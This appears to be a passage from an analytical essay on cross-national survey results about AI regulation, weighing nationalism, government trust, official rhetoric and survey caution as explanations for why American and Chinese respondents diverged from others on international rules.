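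Only 12% of Americans told Pew that the United States was ahead of China, so few think they have a lead to protect. Among Republicans and their leaners, 17% thought the United States was ahead, compared with 9% of Democrats and theirs. This difference could account for at most 8 points of the 20-point party gap on coordinating with other countries, even if everyone who thought the United States was ahead opposed coordination for that reason. But Pew compared the United States only with China. People who think China is ahead may still think the United States is far ahead of every other country and see second place as worth protecting.

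The usual explanation of how a country's lead in AI affects opinion doesn't fit the experiment well. According to *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021), economic nationalists hesitate to support rules that could hamper industries in which their country has an advantage, such as high-tech automation. That is a reason to oppose strict rules of any kind. Yet Americans chose safety over innovation by a wide margin, and a nationalist who had to accept some rule might well prefer one that also bound foreign competitors. The explanation also works only if a lead means being one of the top two countries, because respondents in Britain, Germany and India all leaned towards international rules. The researchers class Britain as a leading AI power, and Germany and India are in the top ten of the index they use.

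National identity explains the American result better. Internationalism was high in Brazil and India, which clearly favoured international rules, and more evenly spread in the United States, where party also divides people. Jungherr and colleagues found that differences in individual attitudes accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries in support for military AI. Lundgren and Tallberg could do the same calculation with their data, weighting each country's sample to have the same mix of internationalist and nationalist respondents, to see whether the American exception disappears.

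The same explanation is hard to test in China. The study of glorification and attachment left China out of its comparison of six countries because the two-part scale didn't work there. Researchers therefore can't yet say whether Chinese respondents are more nationalistic than Americans in the relevant sense.

Trust in the home government may explain the Chinese exception, but it can't explain the American one, since fewer than half of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI. Chinese respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms by the widest margin of the seven, and people who trust their government may see little need for foreign rules. Poushter and colleagues did not survey China, so there is no comparable figure for trust there.

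Official messages don't explain the Chinese result well, because the Chinese government says it wants international AI governance. In July 2025, five months before the survey, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Someone repeating the official position could have chosen the international option. But Chinese officials also stress respect for each country's sovereignty, so the national option was politically safe too.

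The American government has been hostile to international regulation, but not all Americans have agreed. GlobeScan's *Public Support for Globalization Holds Steady (2006–2025)* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans viewed globalization positively in both 2019 and 2025, and concludes that public opinion is steadier than official rhetoric. Trump was president in both years, so the comparison shows that a majority can disagree with a president for years, but it gives little evidence of how opinion responds when the rhetoric changes. Globalization is also a much broader idea than AI rules.

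People in an autocracy may not answer frankly. Chinese respondents gave unusually uniform answers on whether AI requires regulation, with a standard deviation of 1.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 in the other six countries. They also rated all proposals higher. Agreement, habit or caution could explain both patterns. Regime type alone doesn't predict a preference for national rules, because Lundgren and Tallberg also class India as an autocracy, although one with elections.

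Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used KPMG's data from 47 countries and found that people in less democratic countries accept AI more. After adjusting for income, education and knowledge of AI, a country five points lower on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point acceptance scale. The pattern held when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. They suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions mind them less in AI. This might help explain why Chinese respondents barely preferred safety to innovation, but it doesn't explain why they preferred national rules. The correlation could also arise if people in less democratic countries give more guarded answers to surveys.

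The questions about warfare give the best clue to Chinese attitudes. Most publics favoured international rules more strongly for warfare than for any other topic, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans still showed no clear preference. The Chinese preference fits distrust of foreign powers better than a wish to protect an AI industry, which would matter at least as much for AI in the workplace. But this is one result from one survey, and respondents may have been especially careful when answering questions about the army.

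Researchers can check for such caution with a list experiment. People in one group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in a second group do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should follow AI rules that it agrees with other countries, even on weapons." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it. If only 35% agreed when asked directly, about 15% would be hiding their support, and the Chinese lean towards national rules might be smaller than it looks.
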